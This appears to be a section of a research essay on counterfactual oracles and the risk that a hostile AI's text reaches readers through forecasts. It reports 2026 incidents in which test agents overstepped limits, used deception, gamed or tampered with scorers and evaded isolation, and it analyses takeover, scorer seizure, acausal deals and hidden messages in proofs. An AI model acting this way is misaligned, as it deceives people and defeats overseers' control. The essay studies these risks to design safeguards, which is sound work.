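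### An AI author need not be hostile

Most AI systems that write forum posts are presumably trying to do what somebody asked. If one AI author in a hundred is hostile, the 2% starting chance of an AI author gives a 0.02% starting chance of a hostile one. If hostile and harmless AI systems are equally good at producing excellent work, a request for such work raises the chance of a hostile author to about 0.7%, which is over thirty times the starting chance but still small.

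Asking for something that nobody is likely to achieve can make it much more likely that a hostile AI wrote the text. Suppose people ask for a paper that everyone accepts as a full solution to the alignment problem. Humans produce one with probability one in a million, and harmless AI systems with probability one in ten thousand. A hostile AI only has to make a false solution convincing, and it succeeds with probability one in ten.

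| Author | Starting chance | After a request for excellent work | After a request for a full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98% | 33% | 4% |
| Harmless AI | 1.98% | 66% | 9% |
| Hostile AI | 0.02% | 0.7% | 87% |

These figures are invented too, and the last column depends heavily on assuming that faking a solution is a thousand times easier for a hostile AI than finding a real one is for a harmless AI. That seems reasonable for a problem that nobody knows how to solve or how to check solutions to, but it would be unreasonable for a theorem whose proof a computer can verify.

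The last column illustrates the warning from Hubinger and colleagues that asking a model for a full solution can lead it to predict a hostile AI. Conditions meant to exclude AI authors lower the starting chance, but the same multiplication still applies to the chance that remains.

### What AI agents did in July 2026

Two investigations published in August 2026 give some evidence about what AI systems write without approval. The first came from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which had run a cyber security evaluation 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unapproved action on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

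The agents set up false identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to win over people who maintain public software. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that researchers traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they are not 19 independent cases. The runs involved seven models, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters. No model broke out of its sandbox.

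Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that figure can't be used as the starting probability in the calculation because it describes agents on a hacking task with fewer safeguards than usual, not assistants helping with forum posts. The incident is much better evidence that a human name on an account doesn't prove a human wrote the text, even if nobody has told an AI to pose as a person.

These attempts are weak evidence of hostility, because the agents were trying to solve the challenge their testers had set. In its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the institute says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. The institute also says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no resulting harm. A few failed attempts don't show that AI systems are poor persuaders, and a forecast could contain the one attempt in a hundred that works.

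The second investigation concerned an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days. About 700 joined the attack.

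Thirty researchers who each wrote one post a week would need about 45 years to write 70,000 posts. Many of the agents' messages were short, and messages about a hacking test aren't comparable to research papers. But the number of agents on the board grew from one to over 50 within hours, and to roughly 1,200 within five days. If agents joined a human forum that quickly, an oracle that had learned the starting chance that an AI wrote a post from last year's posts could be badly wrong about next year's. A short prediction horizon only partly protects against this, because the whole episode happened within a week.

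The agents' aims were narrower than the scale of the attack suggests. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks and tried to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that they attacked the company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, writes in a summary with the same title that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The researchers relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and they warn that these tools are often unreliable, so they may have missed some cases.

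Both incidents therefore support a higher starting chance of AI authorship on any site that agents can reach, but they are weak evidence of how often an AI author would want to harm its readers. They also suggest that AI authors can't all be classed as harmless or hostile. An agent that writes a misleading message to pass a test is not hostile to humanity, but an oracle that accurately predicts the message will mislead its readers just as much as if the agent were.

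### Disasters that never reach the training data

The agents in the second incident needed the scorer to keep working so that it would give them a pass. A more destructive AI might wreck the equipment that scores an oracle, and then the forecast would not show its takeover. Wei Dai pointed this out in two of his contest entries. In one, the oracle predicts future crimes so that people can prevent them, and an automatic system compares its predictions with a database of crimes. The oracle can't predict a crime that disables the comparison, and he thought this mattered most for the worst crimes, such as launching an unauthorised AI or running a dangerous physics experiment.

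Let $D$ be a disaster and let $S$ mean that the scoring system survives until it has done its job. The oracle earns its score, and receives its training, only when both $E$ and $S$ happen. Its best forecast is therefore

$$P(D \mid E, S) = \frac{P(D \mid E)\,P(S \mid D, E)}{P(S \mid E)}.$$

Suppose that a disaster has a 5% chance of happening this year and that the oracle's forecast would still be scored after one such disaster in ten. If forecasts are always scored in years without a disaster, the oracle should report a risk of about 0.5%. If they are never scored after a disaster, it should report zero. As Wei Dai warned, readers might then feel safe when they aren't. The oracle would be accurate whenever anybody checked, because nobody would be left to check the other cases.

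Some AI takeovers would vanish from the forecast for this reason, but others would remain.

| What happens before the scoring date | Does the scoring still run? | What the forecast can contain |
|---|---|---|
| An AI destroys the scoring system or cuts its power | No | Nothing from this outcome |
| An AI takes over but leaves the scoring system alone | Yes | Whatever the AI publishes or allows people to publish |
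| An AI seizes control of the scoring data | Yes | Text that the AI chooses |
| An AI influences people while public life looks normal | Yes | Text that looks ordinary |
| An AI attacks and fails | Yes | News of the failed attack |
| A frightened government shuts the oracle down | No | Nothing from this outcome |

Wei Dai called the case in the third row "Reward Takeover on Real Earth" in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The July agents are the best evidence that AI systems might try this. They worked for days on ways to fool or tamper with their scorer and its logs, although Greenblatt and the other researchers saw no sign that the agents had altered the original records behind the transcripts.

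The last row removes useful information in the same way, though it doesn't involve a takeover. If an alarming accident leads governments to ban powerful AI systems and confiscate the oracle's hardware, nobody scores the forecast. An oracle asked about AI policy would therefore understate the chance of a strict ban as well as that of a catastrophe.

Readers can take some comfort in this, since the crudest and most violent takeovers pose no danger through this route. But the takeovers that remain in the forecast are a biased sample. Suppose that an AI takes over this year with probability 5%, and that one such AI in ten wants to send text through the oracle and so keeps the scoring running. The rest don't care, and they destroy the scoring nine times out of ten. The forecast then gives a takeover a probability of about 1% instead of 5%, but among the takeovers that remain in it, the share in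 which the AI wants to reach readers rises from 10% to about 53%. The one-in-ten figure is open to dispute, but the bias works in the same direction for any share above zero.

### The proposed repair

Another participant replied to Wei Dai's entry about predicting crime by suggesting that the oracle's box destroy itself if anyone tampered with it after an erasure. The oracle would keep whatever reward the system had last set as the default. Wei Dai answered that this would leave the oracle with no reason to predict an attack.

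The participant then proposed choosing the default so that it did give a reason. As soon as the draw hides the answer, the system rewards the oracle as though an attack had happened. If the operators are still in control later and no attack has come, the system replaces that reward with the correct one. Let $a$ be the true chance of a successful attack and $p$ the chance that the oracle reports. With a squared-error penalty, the expected penalty is

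$$a(1-p)^2 + (1-a)p^2,$$

which is smallest when $p = a$. The oracle now does best by reporting the true risk, even though nobody survives to confirm it.

The idea is ingenious, and it works for an oracle that actually maximises its expected reward. One practical weakness is that a flood or software fault that stops the correction also counts as an attack. The idea also fixes only the warning of an attack. The operators can't set a default for next year's forum posts, as they can for "there will be an attack", because they would have to know what a victorious AI would write.

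Wei Dai had a more basic objection. He agreed that the repair might work if people could directly program an oracle to care about its reward, but in practice they would train one. In every history where people end up with an oracle they can use, the system has gone back and replaced the attack reward with the ordinary one, so the oracle learns that successful attacks don't happen. The uncorrected reward has a lasting effect only in histories where the attack succeeded, and nobody there benefits from what the oracle learned.

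This reply is convincing if the oracle learns only from its own record. An oracle that has also learned a lot about computer security might still work out the risk of an attack, but its training would give it no reason to report that risk.

The exchange led Wei Dai to a more modest use for such forecasts. If attacks sometimes fail, the failures stay in the record, and an accurate oracle will predict them. People can treat a forecast of a failed attack as a warning, as long as they remember that the attack might well succeed. Let $s$ be the chance that an attack succeeds and stops the scoring, and let $f$ be the forecast chance of a failed attack. The chance that somebody attacks at all is

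$$\frac{f}{1 - s + fs}.$$

If the oracle gives a failed attack a 2.2% chance and four in five attacks succeed, the chance of an attack is about 10%. If 99 in 100 succeed, the same forecast implies a chance of about 69%. The forecast is therefore hardest to interpret when the attacker is strongest, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the success rate $s$ for an AI more capable than any they have faced.

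Another suggestion in the same thread uses the blind spot to measure risk. After each erasure, the operators choose at random how much to spend on defence that week and ask the oracle to predict the amount. Suppose they toss a fair coin to choose between a high and a low budget. If the scoring always survives with the high budget but only 80% of the time with the low one, an accurate oracle gives the high budget a probability of about 56% instead of 50%. The operators can infer from the extra six points that a low budget carries a serious risk, even though the oracle never mentions an attack.

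The oracle would have to deduce this bias from its general knowledge, because a team that asks one question a week and loses one answer in a hundred would see an erasure only about once every two years. The method also can't detect an attack that succeeds equally often against either budget, because the oracle would still predict an even split.

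## Whether a hostile AI would try to reach readers in another world

An AI that takes over in the erased world has no obvious reason to write to anyone in ours, where the answer is read, because nothing people do here can help or harm it. Wei Dai raised this in the *Contest* thread, in reply to cousin_it's warning about messages from future AIs. He pointed out that with a counterfactual oracle, the AI has to give up something in its own world to take over a world in which the erasure didn't happen. Whether it would do so depends on how it answers a puzzle called counterfactual mugging.

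An accurate oracle copies propaganda that an AI writes for people in its own world, even if the AI never considers readers in ours. The AI's reasoning about our world matters only if it might lead the AI to write to us on purpose, or to reward an oracle for sending us a message.

### A bet on a coin that has already landed

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an honest being called Omega that can predict what people would do. Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks the player for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the player $10,000, but only if it predicted that the player would pay after tails. The two will never meet again.

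Before the toss, a player who is willing to pay expects to gain

$$-\$100 \times 0.5 + \$10{,}000 \times 0.5 = \$4{,}950,$$

while a player who would refuse expects nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying just loses $100. Anyone who knew about the bet in advance could sign a contract that fined them $1,000 for refusing, but Omega only explains the bet after the toss.

One commenter offered an everyday version of the puzzle. Two lottery tickets remain, one worth $10,000, and a neighbour buys one for $100 on behalf of a friend who is out. The ticket loses, and the neighbour asks the friend for the $100. One reader thought the friend owed it. Another pointed out that the friend also gains by staying on good terms with a neighbour. A hostile AI has no such relationship with anyone in the read world, so it would have to find the puzzle convincing without that incentive.

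The best argument for paying comes from a symmetrical version of the problem. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the player would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and someone who always refuses gains nothing. But the oracle case isn't symmetrical, because the AI gives something up only in the erased world and gains only in the read world.

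### When the message is worth its cost

The world where the answer is erased corresponds to tails. The AI makes its sacrifice there by writing the message, keeping the scoring system running and perhaps hiding its victory until the scoring date. The world where people read the answer corresponds to heads, where the AI may benefit if they act on the message and build an AI with the same aims.

Let $e$ be the probability of erasure, $c$ the cost to the AI in the erased world, and $g$ its expected gain in the read world. An AI that judges its policy from before the draw expects the message to be worth $(1-e)g - ec$, so it pays if

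$$(1-e)\,g > e\,c.$$

With a fair coin, the gain has to exceed $c$. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, the gain only has to exceed $c/99$, and if it hides one in ten thousand, $c/9{,}999$. Rare erasure makes the deal more attractive to this kind of AI, which reasons that it would nearly always have been the one to gain. An AI that counts only the world it finds itself in gives the read world no weight, so it refuses the deal at any erasure rate.

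An AI that controls a planet would need only a tiny share of its resources to send the message. Suppose it gives up a millionth of everything it values to do so, and cares as much about a takeover in the read world as about its own. At a 1% erasure rate, sending the message is worthwhile if it raises the chance of takeover there by at least about one in 99 million. Because that threshold is so low, whether the AI would try depends far more on what kind of agent it is than on the exact figures.

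An unlikely hostile AI has as much reason to make the sacrifice needed to send a message as a likely one, as long as the oracle picks its forecast at random from the texts that might appear. If such an AI arises in a fraction $t$ of erased worlds, it makes the sacrifice in only that fraction of them, and its message appears in only that fraction of forecasts. Both sides of the condition are therefore multiplied by $t$, which cancels. If the oracle instead reports only the most likely text, an unlikely AI would make the sacrifice for a message that nobody receives.

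Omega predicts perfectly, but the oracle has to predict in January what a far more capable AI would write in December. If only one message in a thousand keeps its persuasive power in the oracle's prediction, the threshold at a 1% erasure rate rises from $c/99$ to about $10c$. An AI that had to use a millionth of its resources would still send the message for a one in 100,000 chance of gaining another world.

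The message could also backfire. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega. With the dollar amounts Nesov used, a policy of paying Omega does better only if No-mega turns up less than about 33% of the time. Readers who recognise a hostile message have a similar effect to No-mega, because they learn that such an AI could arise and may prevent it. If the AI expects discovery to harm it more than success would help it, $g$ is negative and it has no reason to write to us.

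### Which agents would pay

Under causal decision theory, an agent should take the action that causes the best results, while under functional decision theory it should make the choice that would turn out best if every copy or prediction of its decision procedure made the same choice.

An AI that follows causal decision theory refuses, because nothing it does in December can change what people read in another world in January. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, a player who follows it also refuses. The player already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying is no evidence that they will receive $10,000. A player who follows updateless decision theory pays, because that theory keeps to the policy that looked best before the coin landed.

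Knowing that an AI favours functional decision theory isn't enough to predict whether it will accept a loss in its own world to reach readers in another. It will if it uses the theory to choose a whole policy as if the draw hadn't happened yet, but not if it first discards every world it knows didn't happen.

The LessWrong Wiki page adds that even a causal agent might pay if the bet were repeated, since paying now would improve its chances next time. This is a weak reason for a hostile AI, which only has to win once. A causal AI might also rewrite itself to honour bets that looked good in advance, but it would gain only on later draws. An AI built in June would be too late to gain from a draw in January, whereas Nesov's player existed before the toss and could have wished for a contract.

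*notes on can you control the past* suggests a reply. People can't control anything before they first exist, but their decision procedure is much smaller and may exist earlier, inside whatever is predicting them. If the oracle works through the AI's reasoning in January, the result goes into an answer the oracle writes before the draw. In this sense, the AI's choice matters in the read world even though nobody there has built the AI.

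That reply is much weaker if the oracle predicts from general knowledge of how hostile AIs behave. The forecast would then contain much the same text whatever this particular AI decided, so the AI could keep its resources and rely on the oracle's predictions about other AIs to supply the message. But if every such AI reasoned this way, an accurate oracle would stop predicting the messages.

The AI also needs a goal that another AI can advance. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, it can value a paperclip factory in the read world. It gains nothing from people there building a different AI if it wants only its own survival or a high number in its own memory.

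An AI that isn't sure which decision theory is right might still try to reach readers in another world because the stakes are so uneven. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) quotes a comment in which Brian Tomasik made a similar point about Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Tomasik said that someone unsure which theory is right may prefer to take only the closed box, because they could gain almost $1 million if that choice is correct, but only $1,000 by taking both boxes if that is correct.

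If a hostile AI gives probability $u$ to the view that it should judge from before the draw, similar reasoning tells it to pay when

$$u\,(1-e)\,g > e\,c.$$

At $u = 10\%$ and $e = 1\%$, any gain above about $c/10$ is enough. This calculation makes the questionable assumption that a gain under one theory is comparable with a loss under another, but it means an AI doesn't have to be convinced by the puzzle to act on it.

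### Deals between oracles

The deals that Armstrong thought oracles might make with one another have a similar structure, but they don't require a hostile AI that cares about other worlds. Suppose the share-price and crop oracles make such a deal. Each gives a dangerous answer that leads its readers to build an AI, and that AI rewards the other oracle only if the other also gave a dangerous answer. The AI that its own readers build can't lower an oracle's score, because people read its answer only in worlds where its score is zero anyway. In the worlds where its score does count, the oracle gets help from the AI that the other oracle's readers build.

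The deal can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the share oracle scores 0.60 on average for an honest answer, and that a dangerous one scores 0.59 if no AI appears and 1 if one does. At a 1% erasure rate, the deal is worthwhile once a dangerous crop forecast has about a 2.5% chance of leading people to build the AI in time. If hiding the message ruined the share oracle's forecast, so that it scored 0 instead of 0.59 when no AI appeared, the chance would have to be about 61%.

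Making the oracles follow causal decision theory helps, but not enough. A causal share oracle takes the crop oracle's answer as fixed, so if it expects that answer to be honest, it expects no reward from a hostile AI and answers honestly too. Armstrong concluded that two causal oracles won't trade. But operators can't choose how everyone else's oracles reason. If the crop oracle follows functional decision theory and commits itself to a dangerous answer, a causal share oracle that can read the crop oracle's code will see that a hostile AI is likely and will give the answer that the AI rewards.

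This example also weakens his conclusion about two causal oracles. If either expects a dangerous answer from the other, its best reply is also a dangerous answer. They are safe together only while each expects the other to be honest. That seems likely for oracles that have never seen such a deal, but it isn't guaranteed.

Armstrong proposed a design in which an oracle rejects every deal of this kind. The oracle first assumes that it, along with any copy or simulation of it, will give some harmless default answer. It works out what everyone else would do in that case, then picks its own best answer as though this choice couldn't affect them. If the share oracle is sure to give the default answer, the crop oracle has nothing to gain from a dangerous answer and answers honestly. The share oracle then does best by answering honestly too.

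He acknowledged the drawbacks. The oracle acts on a false picture of the world, because it responds to what others would do if it gave the default answer, and they may do something else. It would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and betray an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. These handicaps give the oracle reason to design a successor without them, so operators would have to make sure that neither training nor self-improvement removed the rule.

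A rival oracle might also build a successor that can only give the dangerous answer, and present this as an unchangeable fact. Armstrong's oracle would have to recognise the trick and consider what goal the rival was pursuing. The design also doesn't protect oracles that are scored when people read their answers. If such oracles answer in turn and each sees the previous answer, they can build up a dangerous message by ordinary cause and effect, and even causal oracles would do this.

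The most serious objection was a commenter's question about how an oracle could know where it is. Armstrong's design requires the oracle to treat itself as the one in this box, answering this question. If it can't tell which oracle it is, it may choose a policy that suits all the places it might be, and even a causal oracle may then start to cooperate. Like Hubinger and colleagues, the commenter worried that a distant superintelligence could be simulating the oracle's data, and asked why the oracle should treat the real box as special.

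One reply proposed designing the oracle to give zero probability to worlds in which another AI is running the simulation. The commenter answered that this assumes people can build in such a belief before training. Writing it into the question won't work, because the simulation can include the same instruction. The objection seems right for oracles produced by large-scale training, since their designers don't choose their beliefs one by one. The design is still a useful specification of what operators want, but there is no known way to produce it.

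### What language models do with such problems

Armstrong's oracles know each other's code, which competing companies would be unlikely to share. Experiments suggest that language models can cooperate with much less information. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

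The other three behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker even when the two were 100% similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven out of ten games, and never at the highest scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. In further tests, Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were pure noise.

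The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff. Arguments that similar players will choose alike became more common as the score rose, while concern for the players' total welfare stayed rare. So models don't need to care about one another to cooperate in this way, which gives some support to Armstrong's worry. However, Kundu and colleagues took only ten samples of each decision, and cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players. Also, both players in a prisoner's dilemma collect their winnings in the same world, whereas an AI that pays the mugger knows its winnings are in a world that didn't happen.

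Current models understand these theories very well. DTBench has 537 questions about situations in which an agent's decision is informative about what similar agents will do. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, 407 of them have correct answers, and random guessing scores 40%. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 gets 98% right. So if a future AI refuses to pay, it probably won't be because it has never thought of the argument.

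The remaining 130 questions ask what a model would choose. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic found that models that understood the theories better agreed more often with evidential theory than with causal theory. But functional theory may describe Mythos 5 better. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what functional theory or a closely related theory recommended, and it chose that answer in 100 of them. In 12 of the 102, it concluded that functional and evidential theory disagreed, and it followed functional theory in ten of those.

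One of those cases involved a perfect predictor that sends a letter demanding $100 million. It sends the letter only if there's no scandal and the recipient will pay, or if there's a scandal and the recipient will refuse. The scandal would cost $150 million. Evidential theory recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there's no scandal, but functional theory recommends refusing, because a policy of paying doesn't prevent any scandals. Mythos 5 refused. It also named the source paper and stated the "expected answer", so it may have been treating the question as an exam. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected the result, and that no expert had labelled what functional theory recommends.

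Models' stated views can also depend on the amounts of money involved and the wording of the problem. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, all of which took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. When the $1 million prize was cut to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Grok calculated almost the same expected values as DeepSeek but still took only the closed box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025), which describes an earlier informal test, warned that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Its pilot results also suggested that models are less willing to cooperate with a twin than to take only the closed box, although the two problems have the same structure.

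Further training can change the decision theory a model favours. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself, reinforcing attempts that scored above their group's average. If a fraction $p$ of the group cooperates, a cooperator earns about $2p - 1$ points and a defector about $2p$. Defectors therefore always score about one point more, so the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to defection, even though everyone would score more if all cooperated than if all defected.

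After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal theory correct. On DTBench's questions about choices, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal theory and two moved the other way. Kimi applied the new view inconsistently. Before training, it never called cooperation with a twin irrational. Afterward it did so in 18 of 20 answers, but it still never answered yes when asked whether LessWrong's advice on the game was irrational.

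This is good evidence that training can push a model towards the theory under which an agent refuses to pay, but poor evidence that ordinary training will do so, because the researchers chose games that would easily produce the effect. They also asked other models which theory was correct, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional theory 100 times out of 100. If a hostile AI resembled those models, it would at least favour a theory under which paying can be the right choice.

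DTBench's comparison of evidential and causal decision theory can't show whether a model would pay the mugger, because refusing is the right choice under both theories. A more direct test would be to give a model a budget for a task it's trying to complete, tell it that it has already lost a random draw, and see whether it gives up part of the budget to help a copy of itself in the branch that never happened. That test would still only measure how today's assistants treat a small loss, and an AI that had taken over a world might have been trained very differently.

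## How much danger reaches people who act on the forecast, and what precautions help

A hostile AI in the erased world can harm ours only through what people do after reading a forecast, so the danger depends on how often the AI's text appears in forecasts and how readers respond to it.

### Reading one message, and reading thirty

Let $p$ be the chance that a hostile AI arises before the scoring date and writes the message that the oracle forecasts. Let $h$ be the chance that such a message leads its readers into disaster. If people read one message drawn at random from those the oracle considers possible, the risk of disaster is $ph$. If $p$ is 1%, this risk is 1% when hostile messages always succeed and 0.1% when one in ten succeeds.

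For $n$ independent messages, the risk is

$$1-(1-ph)^n.$$

At 1% each, thirty messages carry a risk of about 26%.

The total risk is much lower if the messages share a cause. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one laboratory has lost control of its AI. If it has, half of all forecasts contain hostile text, and if it hasn't, none do. Each forecast still carries a 1% risk, but thirty of them together carry only about 2%.

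This helps only if the oracle can already determine what happened at the laboratory, and the same is true of the parallel runs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss. Otherwise, it may assume a different outcome for each forecast, which makes the risks independent again. Users could avoid this by asking for all thirty answers from a single predicted future. The total risk would then stay at 1%, but an AI that had taken over in that future could write all thirty answers.

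The risk also depends on how many forecasts overlap. A team that reads one forecast a month, each looking a month ahead, at most doubles the danger it already faces. If a hostile AI has a 1% chance of arising each month, a team that reads a new month-ahead forecast every day adds a risk of as much as 26% a month. When the risks are small, the added danger is roughly the ordinary danger multiplied by the number of forecasts whose periods overlap at any one time.

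*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* argues for accepting some risk of manipulation if doing so reduces a more likely danger. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of running out of time to make AI safe and a 1% chance of falling for a hostile forecast. Its chance of avoiding both is 49.5%. If relying more on forecasts moves ten percentage points from the larger risk to the smaller one, that chance rises to about 53%. The post described the risk of manipulation as very low at the time of publication.

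That calculation treats the two dangers as separate, but they have the same source when an oracle forecasts a future that may contain a hostile AI. A team might face a 10% risk of a hostile AI this year, which a year-ahead forecast would cut to 5%. But the forecast has a 10% chance of containing hostile text. If such text always succeeds, reading the forecast raises the team's total risk to 14.5%. Reading it lowers the total only if fewer than about 53% of hostile texts succeed, which depends largely on whether people can catch them.

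### What different answers can carry

People can limit the damage by choosing what kind of answer they ask for. The capacities below are rough, especially for text.

| Answer | Capacity | What a hostile author could do | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share price under £1,000, to the penny | 17 bits | Prompt a bad trade | Compare it with other forecasts |
| A choice from a list of 1,000 | 10 bits | Pick the worst option | Examine every option before asking |
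| A one-page plan | Thousands of bits | Combine harmless steps into something harmful | Review the steps and try some on a small scale |
| A research paper | About 100,000 bits | Teach a false method or argue for a dangerous project | Check the reasoning and repeat the experiments, after reading it |
| A one-megabyte program | 8 million bits | Do harm directly once somebody runs it | Inspect it and test it on an isolated computer |

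Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle that can choose only from a list of permitted answers. To build the list, people could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Nobody knows what that length is. One entrant in *Contest* suggested asking the oracle how few bits it would need to do serious harm, but a malevolent oracle could exaggerate the number.

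People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can still be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where naming an unlikely option makes it likely. They prefer questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing. Operators could also give a counterfactual oracle a short list of possible answers. Erasure would then remove the oracle's incentive to give self-fulfilling answers, while the list would limit what a hostile AI could send.

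A list can carry more information than it appears to. In one of his entries, Wei Dai proposed asking the oracle which neighbourhoods people should evacuate before the next natural disaster. With 100 neighbourhoods there are $2^{100}$ possible lists, so the answer carries 100 bits, enough to spell out about twenty letters.

A short answer can also direct people to a much longer text. In another of his entries, people ask the oracle for the most overlooked comment on a forum. Picking one of a million comments takes only 20 bits, but the comment may be an essay. As long as everything on the forum dates from before the AI existed, a hostile AI could choose which essay people read but couldn't write one.

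His "Bug Finder" is safer still. The oracle names a place in some software and a type of bug, and experts look there. With a million lines of code and four types of bug, the answer carries 22 bits. The experts can check whether the bug exists, so the worst likely result is that they miss a more serious one elsewhere. By contrast, another entrant wanted to ask which molecule on Earth first copied itself. Chemists could test the answer in a laboratory, but only by making whatever molecule the oracle named. It would be much safer to have the oracle choose from a list of molecules that chemists had already examined.

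Sometimes nobody needs to read the answer. One participant suggested having an oracle guess forgotten passwords for bitcoin wallets, with software entering each guess directly, so that people would learn only whether the wallet opened.

Even a mathematical proof that a computer has checked can contain a hidden message. Armstrong pointed out that he could easily hide one in a correct proof by adding unnecessary lemmas and steps. A long proof with 1,000 places where either of two choices would work can carry 1,000 bits, or about 200 letters.

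Other participants suggested accepting only the shortest proof, or using a fixed rule to choose between equally good steps. A computer would check that no shorter proof existed, and nobody would read that check. This would remove most of the room for a message, but showing that a proof is the shortest possible may be far harder than proving the theorem. It would be simpler for the computer to report only that the theorem is true. Mathematicians would lose the explanation, but they could still build on the result.

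### Reading a summary instead of the message

People can also keep a forecast hidden and read only a summary of it. Suppose a team wants to know whether a research project will pay off within a month, and there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI will arise and control the answer. A commenter on Armstrong's message-chain post proposed that the oracle calculate the probability of "yes" and that the team learn only whether that probability is above 20%.

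Let $y$ be the probability of "yes" if no hostile AI arises, and let $u$ be the probability that a hostile AI would answer "yes". The oracle calculates

$$q = 0.99y + 0.01u.$$

Whatever value from 0 to 1 the AI chooses for $u$, $y$ must be above about 19.2% if $q$ is above 20%, and at most about 20.2% if $q$ is 20% or less. The commenter gave slightly looser bounds of 19% and 21%.

The AI can therefore change what the team hears only if $y$ is very close to 20%. A team that funds projects above 20% loses little by turning down one at 20.1%. If the team read a single sampled answer instead, a hostile AI could make that answer "no" for a project with a 90% chance of success.

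The commenter estimated that one bit of influence at most doubles the chance of a hostile AI. For example, if readers would otherwise choose between two actions by tossing a coin, their risk is the average of the two actions' risks, and the worse action can't be more than twice as risky as that average. But ten bits could multiply the risk by up to 1,024, so a team should limit how many threshold questions it asks.

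The method also needs a reliable upper limit on the chance of a hostile AI. If that chance is 10% instead of 1%, a result above 20% shows only that $y$ is above about 11%. If the chance is 25%, the AI can push $q$ above 20% on its own, so such a result gives no information about the project.

A participant in *Contest* suggested protecting other kinds of question with differential privacy. Statisticians use it to publish results from private records, such as medical files, without exposing any one person's data. They add random noise so that changing one record barely changes the probability of any published result.

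In the participant's example, the oracle samples 100 messages, ten of which hostile AIs have written. Nobody reads them. A simple program counts how many sound panicked, adds noise and publishes the total. If each message can change the probability of any total by at most 1%, all ten hostile messages together can change it by a factor of at most

$$1.01^{10} \approx 1.105,$$

or about 10%, even if the AIs cooperate.

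This protection would make the published total much less accurate. With the kind of noise the participant suggested, the total would be wrong by about 100 on average, which makes it useless for a sample of 100 messages. If people let the hostile AIs change a probability by a factor of two, the average error would fall to about 14. People could then distinguish widespread panic from calm, but not 30 panicked messages from 40. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would contain more hostile messages and need more noise. The error would shrink only if hostile AIs wrote a smaller share of the messages.

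Wei Dai rightly objected that differential privacy would rule out many of the most desirable uses of counterfactual oracles, including all his own entries. A forecast of next year's forum posts is valuable because researchers can read the arguments in it, and a summary that barely depends on any one message can't reproduce those arguments. The participant's method could show roughly how many of 100 possible years contain a breakthrough in some field, but not what the breakthrough is. Yet in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong's favourite questions were those whose answers would be the work itself.

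If the answer is a choice from a list, a computer can take a majority vote of several forecasts instead. With five independent forecasts, each with a 1% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least three are hostile is about one in 100,000. This works only if the forecasts don't become hostile for a shared reason, because a takeover that affects all five would make the majority hostile too. Hubinger and colleagues add that a hostile prediction might do harm before anyone reads it, for example if the model predicts that the AI would hack the computer it is running on.

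Another AI could read a long forecast before people do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests this for a proposed system called Scientist AI. One copy answers as though its output won't affect the world, and a second copy judges whether showing people the answer could cause harm. The second copy doesn't change the forecast. If it stopped 19 out of 20 hostile texts, it would reduce a 1% risk to 0.05%. But two copies of one model are likely to have the same weaknesses, so a text that fools researchers may well also fool the second copy.

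### Shorter horizons, uncovered dates and shutdown

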